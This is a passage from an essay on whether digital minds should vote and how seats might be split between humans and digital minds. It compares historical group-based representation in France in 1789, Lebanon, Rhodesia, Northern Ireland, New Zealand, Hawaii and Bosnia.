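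The law could impose a limit much sooner. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people producing a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would presumably restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or by making parents post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs, and similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds. Under an even split, humans voting as a bloc could veto the repeal of such a limit. But a limit in one country does little if firms can build elsewhere, and some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that governments would coordinate in time.

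Capping the number of digital minds would not keep the membership stable either. Shulman and Bostrom note that a hardware owner can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of a newer one. A digital population could stay at 8 billion and yet have completely different voters by the next election. Wyoming, by contrast, had 6,070 births and 5,775 deaths in the year to July 2025, according to the Lovell Chronicle, or about 1 percent of the population in each case.

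### What the experts forecast

Caviola and Saad's survey gives some idea of how long this growth might take. Its participants were 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. They gave numerical estimates and explained their reasoning in writing.

The median participant gave a 20 percent chance that a digital mind will exist by 2030, 40 percent by 2040 and 65 percent by 2100. For 2040, the median was 50 percent among the AI specialists and 15 percent among the professional forecasters, though seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

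The median forecasts of growth were the welfare capacity of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Each step is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, so the forecasts imply a doubling time of just over a month in the second year, rising to about six months between years five and ten. These doubling times are rough, because the medians do not describe any one participant's forecast.

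These forecasts assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, which probably makes the growth look faster. One participant observed that whatever made a digital mind possible by 2040 would probably make many more possible soon afterwards. If the first one arrived in 2090 after a long struggle, the next million might take much longer. The sample may also have raised the estimates, since most participants had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the online forum LessWrong, where people tend to take digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad can't tell whether people in these communities exaggerate the prospect of digital minds or join because they have thought about it carefully.

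The forecasts estimate welfare capacity, not headcount, so they are only a rough guide to the number of voters. The survey considered only minds with at least roughly human capacity, so there can't be many more of these minds than the forecast figure, and there could be far fewer.

Two details of the survey narrow the gap between welfare capacity and votes. Most participants doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times human capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years, which suggests that welfare capacity would grow largely because the number of minds grows. The survey also left out minds with less than human capacity, which one participant expected to outnumber humans very quickly. If some of these minds could still reason about politics well enough to deserve a vote, the electorate could be larger than the forecasts suggest.

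### How many units would digital minds form?

The split is even only if all digital minds belong to one unit, which is far from obvious. If humans are one unit and digital minds form k units, equal representation gives humans a share of 1/(k + 1). With one digital unit humans hold half the seats, with two they hold a third, and with nine they hold a tenth. Reclassifying digital minds can therefore change the human share even if the number of digital minds stays the same.

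There would be serious arguments for dividing digital minds into more than one unit. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some digital minds would differ more from one another than a human mind differs from a cat's. If the difference between humans and digital minds is large enough to justify separate representation, larger differences among digital minds should justify it too. An upload, for example, might have much more in common with its biological relatives than with a digital-born mind that manages power stations, and might reasonably object to sharing senators with that mind.

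Humans could respond by dividing themselves too. Nine human units and nine digital ones would restore the even split, and both sides would then have a reason to keep declaring new kinds. Congress did something similar when it split Dakota Territory into two states, but states need land, which is limited, while new designs for minds might appear every month.

A constitution could avoid this by giving humans half the seats however many kinds of digital mind exist. That would protect the human veto, but units would no longer be equally represented. If there were nine digital units, humans would get nine times as many seats as each of them, and defenders of the rule would have to justify the difference. They could not just cite the Senate, which gives every state the same number of seats.

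### Places without slow movement

Keeping territorial seats and letting digital minds vote in the states where they live would avoid sorting minds into kinds, and states have fairly stable borders. But state populations are stable largely because people move slowly. Wyoming's net gain from migration in the year to July 2025 was 0.3 percent of its population, and at that rate migration would take about 340 years to double it.

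A digital mind could move between servers in different states almost as fast as the network could carry its data, so other states besides Wyoming would be at risk. About 60 million digital minds, distributed in the right proportions, could outnumber the residents of each of the 26 smallest states, which together elect 52 senators. In the doubling example, digital minds would pass 60 million after six doublings, when they would still be a small minority of the country.

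About 40 million digital minds, rather than 60 million, might be enough to win the 52 seats over six years if they moved between elections. Each state elects its two senators in different years, so only about two-thirds of the states hold a Senate election in any election year. The same digital minds could vote in one group of small states, then move to another group two years later.

A digital mind can move only to a place with spare hardware, and building a data centre takes time. This would slow migration, but it would also give data centre owners a lot of power. Caviola and Saad's participants expected companies to produce most digital minds in the first decade. If a company decides where its minds run, it could move voters between states much as companies now move computing jobs to wherever electricity is cheap.

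Legislators could try to prevent this with a waiting period, but a short one would do little because the minds could arrive earlier. A long one would make the state partly closed, like Åland, and *Dunn v. Blumstein* rejected a one-year residence requirement for voting. Legislators could also give each digital mind a permanent home state. But someone would have to choose that state when creating the mind, and a company that wanted more influence in Wyoming could create its minds there. The mind also couldn't change its vote weight by moving, even though the freedom to do so was supposed to make unequal votes between states easier to accept.

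## What happened when political shares were given to groups of people instead of places?

If seats belong to places, digital minds could take over small states by moving between servers. A constitution could avoid this by giving seats to kinds of being, wherever they live. Several countries have similarly divided power between groups of people: France by legal rank, Lebanon by religion, Rhodesia by race, Northern Ireland by political identity and New Zealand by ancestry.

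The rules for joining a group varied widely. A member of the Northern Ireland Assembly could once join one by sending a one-sentence letter, while someone without a Māori ancestor can never join the Māori group. Some groups' shares were fixed, and others changed with the population.

### France: three orders with one vote each

In 1789 Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, to deal with a financial crisis. It had three orders: the clergy, the nobility and the Third Estate, which was everyone else. By custom each order met separately and had one vote, so the clergy and the nobility could outvote the rest of France by two to one.

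The best-known attack on this system is *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet that the clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès published in January 1789. An English text appears with Lembcke and Weber's *Introduction to Sieyès's Political Theory* (2014). Sieyès estimated that France had 81,400 clergy and at most 110,000 nobles among 25 or 26 million people. To estimate the number of nobles, he counted about 10,000 in Brittany and multiplied by eleven, because Brittany had one-eleventh of the population. On his figures, a noble's vote weighed about 228 times as much as a commoner's, and a clergy member's about 308 times as much. In the US Senate, a Wyoming resident's vote weighs 67 times as much as a Californian's.

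The Third Estate demanded deputies from its own ranks, as many deputies as the other two orders had together, and voting by head instead of by order. Sieyès insisted that the three demands were inseparable, because extra deputies would be useless to an order that still had one vote out of three. In December 1788 the royal council granted the extra deputies but did not mention how the assembly would vote.

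Even if the king had granted everything the Third Estate asked for, each member of the two privileged orders would still have had about 131 times the vote weight of a commoner, since fewer than 200,000 people would have had half the deputies. But the Third Estate would no longer have been permanently outvoted, because with votes counted by head, a few sympathetic priests or nobles could have given it a majority.

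Sieyès argued that citizens have an equal right to representation, and that ten people's wills cannot cancel out a thousand people's. He noted that everybody thought it fair for the large district of Poitou to send more deputies than the small district of Gex. He reasoned that if numbers mattered between places, they should matter between orders too. This argument would not persuade a defender of the United States Senate, where large and small states have equal representation.

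Sieyès's argument about vetoes is harder for such a defender to avoid. The privileged orders wanted to keep a veto over anything that might hurt their interests. Sieyès asked how France could abolish an abuse if the people who profited from it had to agree. He concluded that the orders could not properly vote together, whether by head or by order, because no way of dividing the votes between them would produce a common will. He wanted to abolish the orders as political units, and a fairer split between them would not have satisfied him for long.

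Commoners could enter the other two orders, the clergy and the nobility. Any Catholic man could in principle become a priest, and Sieyès estimated that nineteen-twentieths of the clergy came from the Third Estate. The nobility was mostly hereditary. Sieyès remarked that one can keep a dishonest man out of the Church, but "how can one prevent him from being born?" But rich commoners could buy certain royal offices that made them noble.

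People who had entered the nobility by this expensive route sometimes closed it to others. According to Sieyès, ennobled lawyers had decided to reserve legal offices for the families that already held them. From 1781, a young man had to prove four generations of nobility on his father's side to become an army officer without first serving in the ranks. In some provinces, the older nobles refused to sit with anyone whose family had been noble for less than a century, but elsewhere they admitted newer nobles to stop them siding with the Third Estate.

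Sieyès thought ennoblement did nothing for the commoners left behind, because once a man had privileges, his interests were opposed to theirs and he could no longer speak for them. Critics objected that excluding such men would deprive the Third Estate of its most enlightened and courageous members. He replied that an army does not ask deserters to defend its camp, even if they were its best soldiers. His argument is a problem for any defence of unequal votes that relies on people being able to change groups. If changing groups is expensive, as uploading might be, it helps those who can pay and may leave the others with fewer capable leaders.

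The Estates-General opened on 5 May 1789 and reached deadlock within a day. The Third Estate began meeting alone and invited the other orders to join it. On 17 June it declared itself the National Assembly. On 27 June, less than eight weeks after the opening, the king ended the system of separate orders by telling the remaining clergy and nobles to join.

Parish priests were among the first to join the Third Estate, as one would expect if people recruited into an order keep some loyalty to the group they came from. But they were also poor and resented the bishops, who were mostly noble. The crown was nearly bankrupt and bread was expensive, so the voting rule was only one of several reasons for the collapse.

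### Lebanon: fixed shares for religions

Before and during Lebanon's civil war of 1975 to 1990, Christians had six seats in parliament for every five that Muslims had. The usual justification for the Christian majority was the 1932 census, the country's most recent official one, which found slightly more Christians than Muslims.

In October 1989 Lebanese politicians meeting in Taif, Saudi Arabia, agreed to divide the seats in parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. The agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Taif Accords* (2024), provides for a chamber of 108 members. Within each half, the denominations share the seats in proportion to their size. The president signed the necessary constitutional amendments on 21 September 1990, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*, which lists 18 officially recognised sects. The chamber later grew to 128 members.

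The New World Encyclopedia's *Taif Agreement* argues that ordinary elections would have produced a Muslim majority, at least without the votes of Lebanese living abroad, most of whom are Christian. Without a census, nobody can say exactly how unequal the present division is. If Christians were 40 percent of the population, they would have 1.5 times as many seats per person as Muslims, and if they were a third, twice as many. Both ratios are much smaller than those in the Senate.

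These ratios also describe seats better than votes. Voters of every sect in a Lebanese district help elect all of its deputies, so a candidate for a Christian seat in a mixed district may need Muslim votes, and vice versa. This gives politicians some reason to appeal to the other religion, which they would lack if each religion voted separately.

Splitting seats equally between Christians and Muslims lets Lebanon avoid counting them, which would risk serious conflict. But a community with more seats than its numbers justify has a reason to oppose any census. A polity with a fixed human share might similarly lose interest in counting digital minds, though it would still need some way to stop the same mind from voting twice.

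Of these cases, Lebanon's sects come closest to groups that people can move between. Children take their father's sect in the civil register, but adults can convert to another recognised sect and change their registration. Converts may also come under a different religious law on matters such as marriage, because that law depends on a person's sect. Under the United Nations text, the heads of the sects can challenge laws on personal status and religious education before the constitutional council.

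Suppose a Lebanese Muslim complains that Christians have too many seats, and somebody tells her she is free to become a Christian. Most people would find this answer much worse than telling a Californian to move to Wyoming, even if converting took no money or time, because she would have to profess something she does not believe. So a group can accept newcomers and still be one that nobody should have to join to gain political influence. For some groups, a legal right to change membership does less to excuse inequality than it does for states.

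The arrangement was supposed to be temporary. The United Nations text calls the end of political sectarianism "a fundamental national objective" and provides for a phased plan, which a national council under the president would help to design. Once Lebanon had elected a parliament without religious quotas, it would add a senate that represented kinds of people, namely all of the country's "spiritual families". The senate would have powers only over crucial issues.

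More than 35 years later, Lebanon still divides its seats by sect and has no such senate. The New World Encyclopedia notes that the agreement set no timetable. The agreement also left the task to a parliament with equal numbers of Christians and Muslims, so deputies who owed their seats to the quotas would have to vote to end them. Sieyès had raised the same problem when he asked how anyone could abolish an abuse if its beneficiaries had a veto.

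The cabinet has a weaker version of the same protection. If ministers cannot agree on a major issue, such as war, the budget or the election law, a decision needs a two-thirds majority. When half the ministers are Christian and half are Muslim, a united half therefore needs the support of at least a third of the other half. But a single faction cannot always block a decision.

The fighting ended soon after the agreement, but it is hard to attribute much of this to the equal split, because the agreement also required militias to disarm within six months and allowed Syrian troops, already in the country, up to two years to help the government regain control. Similarly, the six-to-five ratio was one grievance among many before the war.

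### Rhodesia: a test that few Africans could pass

A white minority governed Southern Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe. For most of their history, its voting laws did not mention race. Anyone who met certain tests of income, property and education could vote. In June 1961, while presenting a new constitution to the House of Commons, a British minister described the system as a single roll of voters that people could join by meeting either ordinary or lower qualifications, according to Hansard (1961), the official record of debates.

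The Spectator's *Gouty Tortoises*, an article hostile to the new constitution, called its voting system an "ostensible common roll". Voters would be divided into an upper roll, in practice European, and a lower roll, in practice African. Each roll would have some influence over the other's seats, but the article predicted that this would make no significant difference. By its count, 220,000 Europeans would have fifty representatives and two and a half million Africans would have fifteen, in a house where no black person had ever sat.

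If we treat those seats as belonging to the two races, each European had about 38 times the vote weight of an African. That is lower than the Senate ratio between Wyoming and California, although hardly anyone would call the Rhodesian system fairer. So a large ratio can't be the only thing wrong with such a system. Europeans had 50 of the 65 seats and could govern without any African support, whereas Wyoming has two of the 100 Senate seats. White legislators also controlled much of what happened to Africans outside politics, so the system was less open to Africans than it appeared.

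Africa South, an anti-apartheid magazine, described an earlier attempt to extend the vote to more Africans. Garfield Todd, the prime minister, had forced through a law creating a special voters' roll with lower qualifications. Estimates suggested that only 8,000 to 10,000 Africans would gain the vote, at most about 0.4 percent of the African population of two and a half million. Todd had also increased aid to African schools and hospitals and raised the basic minimum industrial wage from £4 10s to £6 10s a month. His colleagues revolted, which the magazine attributed to his liberalism on race.

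Formally, an African who studied, saved and found a well-paid job could join the upper roll. But the government that set the qualifications also heavily influenced African schools and wages. It could limit the number of African voters by raising the qualifications or keeping Africans too poor to meet them, without writing a racial rule. Wyoming has no comparable power over Californians, who can become Wyoming voters by moving there.

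A test for digital minds could have the same fault. Suppose a law gave votes to any digital mind that owned property and had lived independently for five years. Humans could keep the number of digital voters near zero by refusing to let digital minds own property, even though the law might look neutral.

According to Hansard, the 1961 constitution would replace the powers Britain had reserved over the colony with a Declaration of Rights and a Constitutional Council as protections. The Spectator thought this would clear the way for a white leader like Hendrik Verwoerd, South Africa's prime minister and a leading architect of apartheid. In 1965 the white government declared independence without British consent.

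*The Rhodesian constitutional dispute* (2023) explains that the independence constitution kept the essence of the 1961 one, but that the 1969 constitution abolished the common roll and introduced openly racial voting for the first time. It also cut the number of directly elected black members and added others nominated by "tribal" electoral colleges. The government, which was counting on the support of tribal leaders, therefore controlled how many seats black Rhodesians had and, to some extent, who would fill them. A company that designs digital minds could gain even more control over the digital half of a legislature.

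Rhodesia's new constitution allowed black representation to rise until it equalled white representation, but no further. *The Rhodesian constitutional dispute* describes this as permanently excluding black majority rule. Equal seats were the most that the ruling white minority would ever concede to the black majority. By The Spectator's population figures, parity would have given each white Rhodesian's vote about 11 times the weight of a black Rhodesian's. Similarly, an even split of seats between 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds would give each human's vote ten times the weight of a digital mind's.

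Humans could still have a very different motive from white Rhodesians, who were protecting land and wealth that settlers had taken from the people they excluded. Humans might be trying to protect their lives from a much more powerful population. But the same voting rule could serve either purpose, so anyone who proposes it for humans has to explain why their case is better.

The Rhodesian system ended after a long guerrilla war and international sanctions. Black and white adults voted in the 1980 elections that led to Zimbabwe's independence. White voters kept 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house until 1987, far more than their numbers justified but too few to block ordinary laws alone. Zimbabwe could use a fixed share as a temporary reassurance because the majority was able to end it once the agreed period was over.

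### Northern Ireland: members who choose their own group

The Belfast Agreement of 1998 created an assembly whose members register as Nationalist, Unionist or Other. Nationalists broadly favour a united Ireland and Unionists favour staying in the United Kingdom. Nobody checks a member's religion or ancestry, and voters do not have to register under a label.

Labels matter when a decision needs support from both communities. There are two ways to show this support:

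- **Parallel consent:** a majority of all members voting, a majority of the Nationalists and a majority of the Unionists.
- **Weighted majority:** 60 percent of all members voting, with at least 40 percent of the Nationalists and 40 percent of the Unionists.

Under parallel consent, Nationalists and Unionists each have a veto, however many seats they hold, so the two groups have equal power. Members who register as Other have much less power because they count only towards the overall total.

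In a debate recorded by the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001), Peter Robinson of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) explained why decisions needed the consent of both communities. Nationalists had never accepted the old Unionist-run parliament, and Unionists had brought down an earlier power-sharing government. The Assembly had also foreseen that members might change labels just to affect a vote, so its rules required 30 days' notice and made any change last until the next Assembly.

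In November 2001 those precautions caused a problem. David Trimble, a Unionist who supported the agreement, needed parallel consent to return as First Minister alongside the Nationalist Mark Durkan. A large majority of the Assembly supported the pair, but slightly more than half of the Unionists did not. The Women's Coalition, a small party whose two members had registered as Other, proposed letting Assembly members change labels immediately.

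The proposal passed on 2 November by 65 votes to 30, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly record. Only 26 of the 56 Unionists voting supported it, but this was above the 40 percent that a weighted majority required. Jane Morrice then became a Unionist and her colleague Monica McWilliams became a Nationalist. Trimble and Durkan won 72 of 102 votes, including those of all 38 Nationalists, but the Assembly's record of the vote shows that they still had only 29 of the 59 Unionists, one fewer than they needed.

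The Alliance Party's five members had also registered as Other, and they objected to the whole system of labels. Their leader, David Ford, had promised on the Friday that the party would not "dress up for Hallowe'en". The journalist Cadwallader reported that by late Saturday it had agreed to help Trimble's election in return for a review of the voting rules. The Irish Times' *Alliance will help Trimble election today* predicted 31 Unionist votes to 30.

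On 6 November the Assembly relaxed the rule again, and three Alliance members changed their label to Unionist by letter. Trimble and Durkan won with 31 of 60 Unionist votes, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's published count. They received 70 votes in total, two fewer than when they had lost. Without the four members who had changed their label to Unionist, they would have had 27 of 56 Unionist votes and lost again.

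| | 2 November | 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| All votes in favour | 72 of 102 | 70 of 99 |
| Nationalists in favour | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Unionists in favour | 29 of 59 | 31 of 60 |
| Result | Defeat | Election |

Opponents said that this made the safeguard meaningless. Peter Weir, a Unionist who had voted against Trimble, imagined 28 Unionists becoming Nationalists for a single vote to supply the necessary 40 percent of Nationalist support. His arithmetic was correct, because 28 Unionists added to the chamber's 38 Nationalists would have made up 42 percent of the enlarged group. They could have met the requirement without persuading any real Nationalists.

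Morrice answered part of this criticism well in the Northern Ireland Assembly debate, where she explained that her party drew its members and voters from all three groups. It had first tried to register as Unionist, Nationalist and Other at the same time, but the Assembly refused. She also complained that the votes of members who registered as Other had no value in the decision. A system with two privileged labels has no good place for people who fit both or neither. Uploads could have the same complaint if they had to pick one label under a constitution that recognised only humans and digital minds.

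On both days most Unionists voted against relaxing the rule, but the weighted majority allowed a minority of them to change who could count as a Unionist. The newcomers then helped make up the Unionist majority that parallel consent required. These votes undermine the argument by Alban Maginness, a Nationalist, that the real safeguard was the need for support from both communities before the rules could change. A strict veto gives a group little protection if a weaker form of consent is enough to change its membership.

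Robinson proposed that members could change their label only if a majority of those already using the new one approved. The Assembly rejected this by 70 votes to 29. The rule would have kept out the Alliance members, but it would also have let Unionists reject a sincere convert whose votes they disliked. Members would still have chosen their own first label, but each group would then have decided who could join it, as the ennobled lawyers did in France.

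The United Kingdom Parliament adopted another solution in 2006, which lets members change their label only if they join, leave or change parties. They still choose their first label freely, but a later switch requires a public step with political consequences. Trimble's government lasted less than a year anyway. The Assembly was suspended again from 15 October 2002, according to ARK's *Who's on the Executive?*, after allegations of republican spying unrelated to the labels.

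If anyone could register as human by sending a letter, a fixed human share would protect nobody. Attaching a risk or loss to the choice would help only if digital minds faced it too. A politician who leaves her party risks her career, but a digital mind might make a copy of itself to register as human and lose nothing.

### New Zealand: separate seats without heavier votes

New Zealand has had separate seats for Māori, its indigenous people, since 1867. Only people of Māori descent may enrol on the Māori roll. One Māori ancestor is enough, however distant, and voters declare their own descent. They can enrol on the general roll instead, and since 2023 they have been able to switch at any time except in the period before an election. The unit is therefore closed to outsiders, though its members can leave.

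There were four Māori seats from the 1860s until the 1990s, regardless of the size of the Māori population. Fixing the number of seats can protect a shrinking group, but as the Māori population grew, it left Māori voters with fewer seats than their numbers would have justified.

The Electoral Act 1993 tied the number of Māori seats to the size of the Māori electoral population. Officials start with the South Island, which always has 16 general seats, and divide its general electoral population by 16 to find how many people each seat should represent. They then divide the Māori electoral population by that number and round to the nearest whole seat. The Māori electoral population depends partly on how many people of Māori descent choose the Māori roll, and includes a corresponding share of those who are not enrolled, such as children.

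Suppose a seat should represent 70,000 people and the Māori electoral population is 500,000. Dividing gives 7.14, which rounds to seven Māori seats of about 71,400 people each, so a vote on the Māori roll weighs about 2 percent less than average. Rounding adds or removes at most half a seat, so with seven seats, the present number, the average population of a Māori seat can differ from the target by at most about 7 percent. Voters on both rolls also cast a party vote, which counts equally throughout the country and largely determines how many seats each party gets.

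Switching between the Māori and general rolls barely changes anyone's vote weight, whereas moving to Wyoming dilutes the votes already there. If many Māori move to the general roll, the number of Māori seats eventually falls too, so those who stay keep roughly the same vote weight. Someone without Māori ancestry therefore loses no voting power by being excluded from the Māori roll, though she may still object to separate rolls on other grounds.

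New Zealand's Māori seats give Māori voters representatives who must win their support, even if Māori are a minority in every general electorate. Māori voters don't get a veto, and Parliament could abolish the seats by ordinary law. If 8 billion humans shared a legislature with 80 billion digital minds, and seats were similarly allotted by population, humans would fill about 9 percent of them. Humans would have their own representatives, but a united digital majority could still pass any law.

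### Comparing the five systems

| | Could outsiders join? | Did the group's share follow its numbers? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France, 1789** | Clergy by vocation, nobility mainly by birth or a costly office | No, one vote per order | The orders collapsed as separate chambers in under eight weeks |
| **Lebanon** | Yes, by converting | Not between the two religions, but yes between denominations within each | Six to five became parity after a civil war, and a temporary rule lasted |
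| **Rhodesia** | In form yes, in practice very few until 1969, then no | No, with parity as the limit for black Rhodesians after 1969 | War, then elections open to all races |
| **Northern Ireland** | Yes, by declaration, with tighter limits on later changes | Seats did, but each main group's veto did not | Members changed labels to win a vote, and Parliament tightened the rule |
| **New Zealand** | No, but members may use the general roll | No until the 1990s, yes since | The seats survive with nearly equal vote weights |

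Groups that people can join have not always fared better than closed ones. Lebanon's communities accept converts, and its politics have often been unstable. The Māori electoral roll is open only to people of Māori descent, and New Zealand has been far more peaceful. But Lebanon has also had foreign armies on its territory, and its groups have vetoes that Māori do not. Countries often divide power between groups because those groups already distrust each other, so conflict may be a cause of these arrangements as well as a result. Adding more cases, such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, would not solve this problem.

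The histories are more useful as evidence of how people join groups, switch between them and keep others out once membership carries extra power. French lawyers bought their way into the nobility and then tried to exclude others. White Rhodesians set a test they could make as hard as they liked, then replaced it with a racial rule when even the test seemed too risky. Politicians in Northern Ireland changed groups for a single vote. People in New Zealand have less reason to do any of this, because the roll a person is on makes almost no difference to the weight of her vote.

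American states avoid most of these struggles, even though votes in small states count for much more. One reason is that Wyoming's residents might like to keep Californians from moving there and voting, but federal courts would stop them. In a polity of humans and digital minds, someone would have to decide who counted as human, and it is hard to see who could do so without belonging to one of the two groups.

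## Does a permanent line weaken or strengthen the case for equal weight?

Suppose a constitution drew a line between humans and digital minds that nobody could ever cross. Some people would say that this makes unequal votes worse, because a digital mind whose vote counted for less would be a lesser citizen for life, whatever it did (the status argument). Others would say that a permanent line is a reason to give the smaller side extra votes, because people who can neither leave a group nor hope to win as members of it need protection the most (the protection argument).

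Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds. The status argument is about what an even split of seats does to digital minds, and the protection argument is about what might happen to humans without it. Both could be sound. If they are, it matters a great deal whether humans can be safe without demeaning digital minds.

### Traits that nobody can change

American lawyers call a trait immutable if a person can't change it. The best-known statement of the idea comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973). Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, applied for a larger housing allowance and for medical benefits for her husband. Male officers received these benefits for their wives automatically, but a female officer had to prove that her husband relied on her for more than half of his support. Frontiero's husband didn't, because veterans' benefits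 covered $205 of his $354 in monthly expenses.

Eight of the nine justices sided with the couple. Four of them reasoned that sex, like race and national origin, is "an immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth", so penalising people for it conflicts with the principle that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility. The other four reached the same result without adopting this reasoning, so it never had the force of a majority opinion.

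Those four justices did not treat immutability as enough. Intelligence and physical disability can be permanent too, but they may affect what a person can do, while sex frequently has no bearing on it. This distinction matters for digital minds because a mind that can be copied thousands of times poses a problem for elections that a human does not. But a law that gave every digital mind's vote less weight would also apply to a mind that had never made a copy and had no means of making one. The Air Force rule was similarly broad. It treated all wives as dependants and all husbands as breadwinners, which saved the government some paperwork. A rule about copying itself, such as one making duplicates share a vote, would address the problem without burdening digital minds that do not cause it.

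Lawyers also disagree about what "immutable" means. Helfand's *The Usual Suspect Classifications* argues that the important part of *Frontiero* is the accident of birth, and that a trait can qualify even if people can change it. American law already protects some people who could easily escape a burden. Justia's *The New Equal Protection* describes *Nyquist v. Mauclet*, in which a law limited student aid to citizens and to foreigners who were applying for citizenship or promised to apply once eligible. Any foreigner could have qualified by signing a statement, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1977 because it burdened only foreigners.

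Religion is an even clearer example, since people can convert and the law still protects them from discrimination. *Against Immutability* (Clarke 2015) describes how courts have stretched immutability to cover traits too important for anyone to be asked to change, including religion and sexual orientation. This fits the Lebanese Muslim who would rightly resent being told to become a Christian to get a heavier vote. But Clarke criticises both the old version, which requires judges to decide which traits people are to blame for, and the new one, which requires them to decide which traits are important. Clarke argues that both distract from the real aim of employment discrimination law, which is to combat unreasonable and systemic bias.

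If the same is true of voting, the status argument does not mainly depend on permanence. A lighter vote that reflected contempt for digital minds would be wrong even if any of them could become human over a weekend. Permanence makes things worse for a simpler reason. The affected voters can do nothing to get relief and may have to live with the rule for a very long time.

### Voting by ancestry in Hawaii

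The status argument and the protection argument conflicted in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000). The Office of Hawaiian Affairs, a state agency, ran programmes for descendants of Hawaii's original inhabitants. Only people with an ancestor living in the islands in 1778, the year Captain Cook arrived, could vote for its nine trustees, though a single distant ancestor was enough. Rice, a citizen of Hawaii, had no such ancestor and so could not vote.

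The state argued that this rule concerned where a person's ancestors lived on a certain date, not race. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that ancestry was being used as a proxy for race, noting that the drafters had replaced "races" with "peoples" while explaining that the two meant the same. It held that the rule violated the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids racial restrictions on voting. It also gave a moral reason close to the status argument, that judging people by ancestry instead of by their own merit and qualities demeans their dignity and worth.

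Native Hawaiians could make a strong protection argument. They had their own kingdom until a group of westerners backed by American forces removed the queen in 1893. By 1919 they held only 6.23 percent of the property in the islands, according to tax returns that Congress examined. Pino complains in *Colonizing History* that the Court left out the history of the office, which manages land held in trust for Native Hawaiians. The limit on voting was meant to ensure that the trustees represented them.

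The Court did not let this need outweigh the harm to Rice, since the Fifteenth Amendment makes no exception for racial rules with good motives. But the Court distinguished Hawaii's election from those of American Indian tribes, which may exclude outsiders because their elections are the internal affairs of a partly sovereign people. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs belonged to the state, and Rice was a citizen of that state too.

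Humans could use the same distinction. A separate human assembly could run human schools and hospitals without giving digital minds a vote, much as a tribe runs its own affairs. It would help less with the matters most likely to threaten humans, such as how much land and electricity data centres may use, because digital minds would have an equally direct interest in them.

*Rice* was about a man who had no vote at all in the election, and the Court treated the equal weight of votes as a separate constitutional requirement. The case therefore does not settle how to judge a vote that merely counts for less. A series of European cases about Bosnia and Herzegovina comes closer, because that country's constitution excludes some people and gives unequal weight to others.

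### Three peoples and everyone else in Bosnia

The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 contained a constitution that names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". It calls everyone else "Others", including Roma, Jews and anyone who declines to identify with one of the three peoples. The upper chamber of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five delegates from each constituent people and none from the Others. Regional legislators choose the delegates, and no law can pass without the chamber's approval.

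The 2013 census, whose results the authorities in the mainly Serb half of the country disputed, gives an idea of the weights.

| | Population | Delegates | People per delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniaks | 1.77 million | 5 | 354,000 |
| Serbs | 1.09 million | 5 | 217,000 |
| Croats | 0.54 million | 5 | 109,000 |
| Others and undeclared | 0.13 million | 0 | – |

A Croat has about 3.2 times as much representation in the chamber as a Bosniak. Someone classed as an Other has none unless she declares an affiliation she may not feel.

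Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for Bosnia's House of Peoples or for its three-member presidency, which has one seat for each constituent people. They challenged their exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights, and in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the Grand Chamber ruled for them on both. The judges accepted that the rules had served to end a war marked by genocide and ethnic cleansing, and that peace had required the consent of the three peoples who were fighting. But they held that this could not justify shutting everyone else out 14 years later. They added that Bosnia need not abandon power-sharing or adopt simple majority rule, because there are ways to share power without excluding other communities altogether.

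Two later cases widened the principle. Azra Zornić won in 2014 after refusing to declare any ethnic affiliation. Ilijaz Pilav, who won in 2016, did belong to a constituent people, the Bosniaks, but he lived in the mainly Serb region, where only a Serb can be elected to the presidency. He could have become eligible by moving to the other region, but the Court held that a right he could use only by leaving his home was not enough. A Californian who is told to move to Wyoming might make a similar objection.

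Slaven Kovačević then brought a complaint as a voter rather than a candidate. He lived in Sarajevo and did not identify with any of the three peoples. He argued that the combined ethnic and territorial rules kept him from voting for the candidates who best represented his views. In August 2023 a chamber of judges agreed by six votes to one. It objected that the system made ethnic representation more important than political representation. It also suggested that a house reserved for the three peoples might be acceptable if it had only a narrowly defined veto over their vital interests instead of full legislative power.

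The case then went to the Grand Chamber, which in June 2025 declared the application inadmissible. It did not decide whether the electoral rules discriminated against voters like Kovačević, and the 2023 judgment never became final. The earlier judgments still stand, but Bosnia had not amended the provisions by June 2025.

All the rulings still in force are about people who could not stand for office. None holds that giving equal numbers of delegates to 1.77 million Bosniaks and 0.54 million Croats wrongs the Bosniaks. The Court has generally tolerated unequal vote weights. In *Mathieu-Mohin and Clerfayt v. Belgium* (1987), a case about Belgium's language groups, it said that the right to free elections does not require every vote to have equal weight in the outcome.

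There is a moral reason to treat exclusion as worse than unequal weight. A Bosniak's share of the chamber is small because there are many Bosniaks, but the constitution gives her people the same standing as Croats and Serbs, while it gives Finci's people none. Similarly, an even split between humans and digital minds would give each digital mind's vote less weight only because digital minds were numerous, while a mind that fitted neither category might get no representation. But this defence of unequal weight has limits. A Bosniak lawyer who thinks of herself mainly as a lawyer, or as a parent, may take little comfort in her people's equal standing when she personally has less than a third of a Croat's share.

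### Voters who always lose

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives the most careful version of the protection argument, particularly in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He is concerned with persistent minorities, groups that lose nearly every vote that matters to them and have no prospect of joining a majority. Indigenous peoples in rich countries are a common example.

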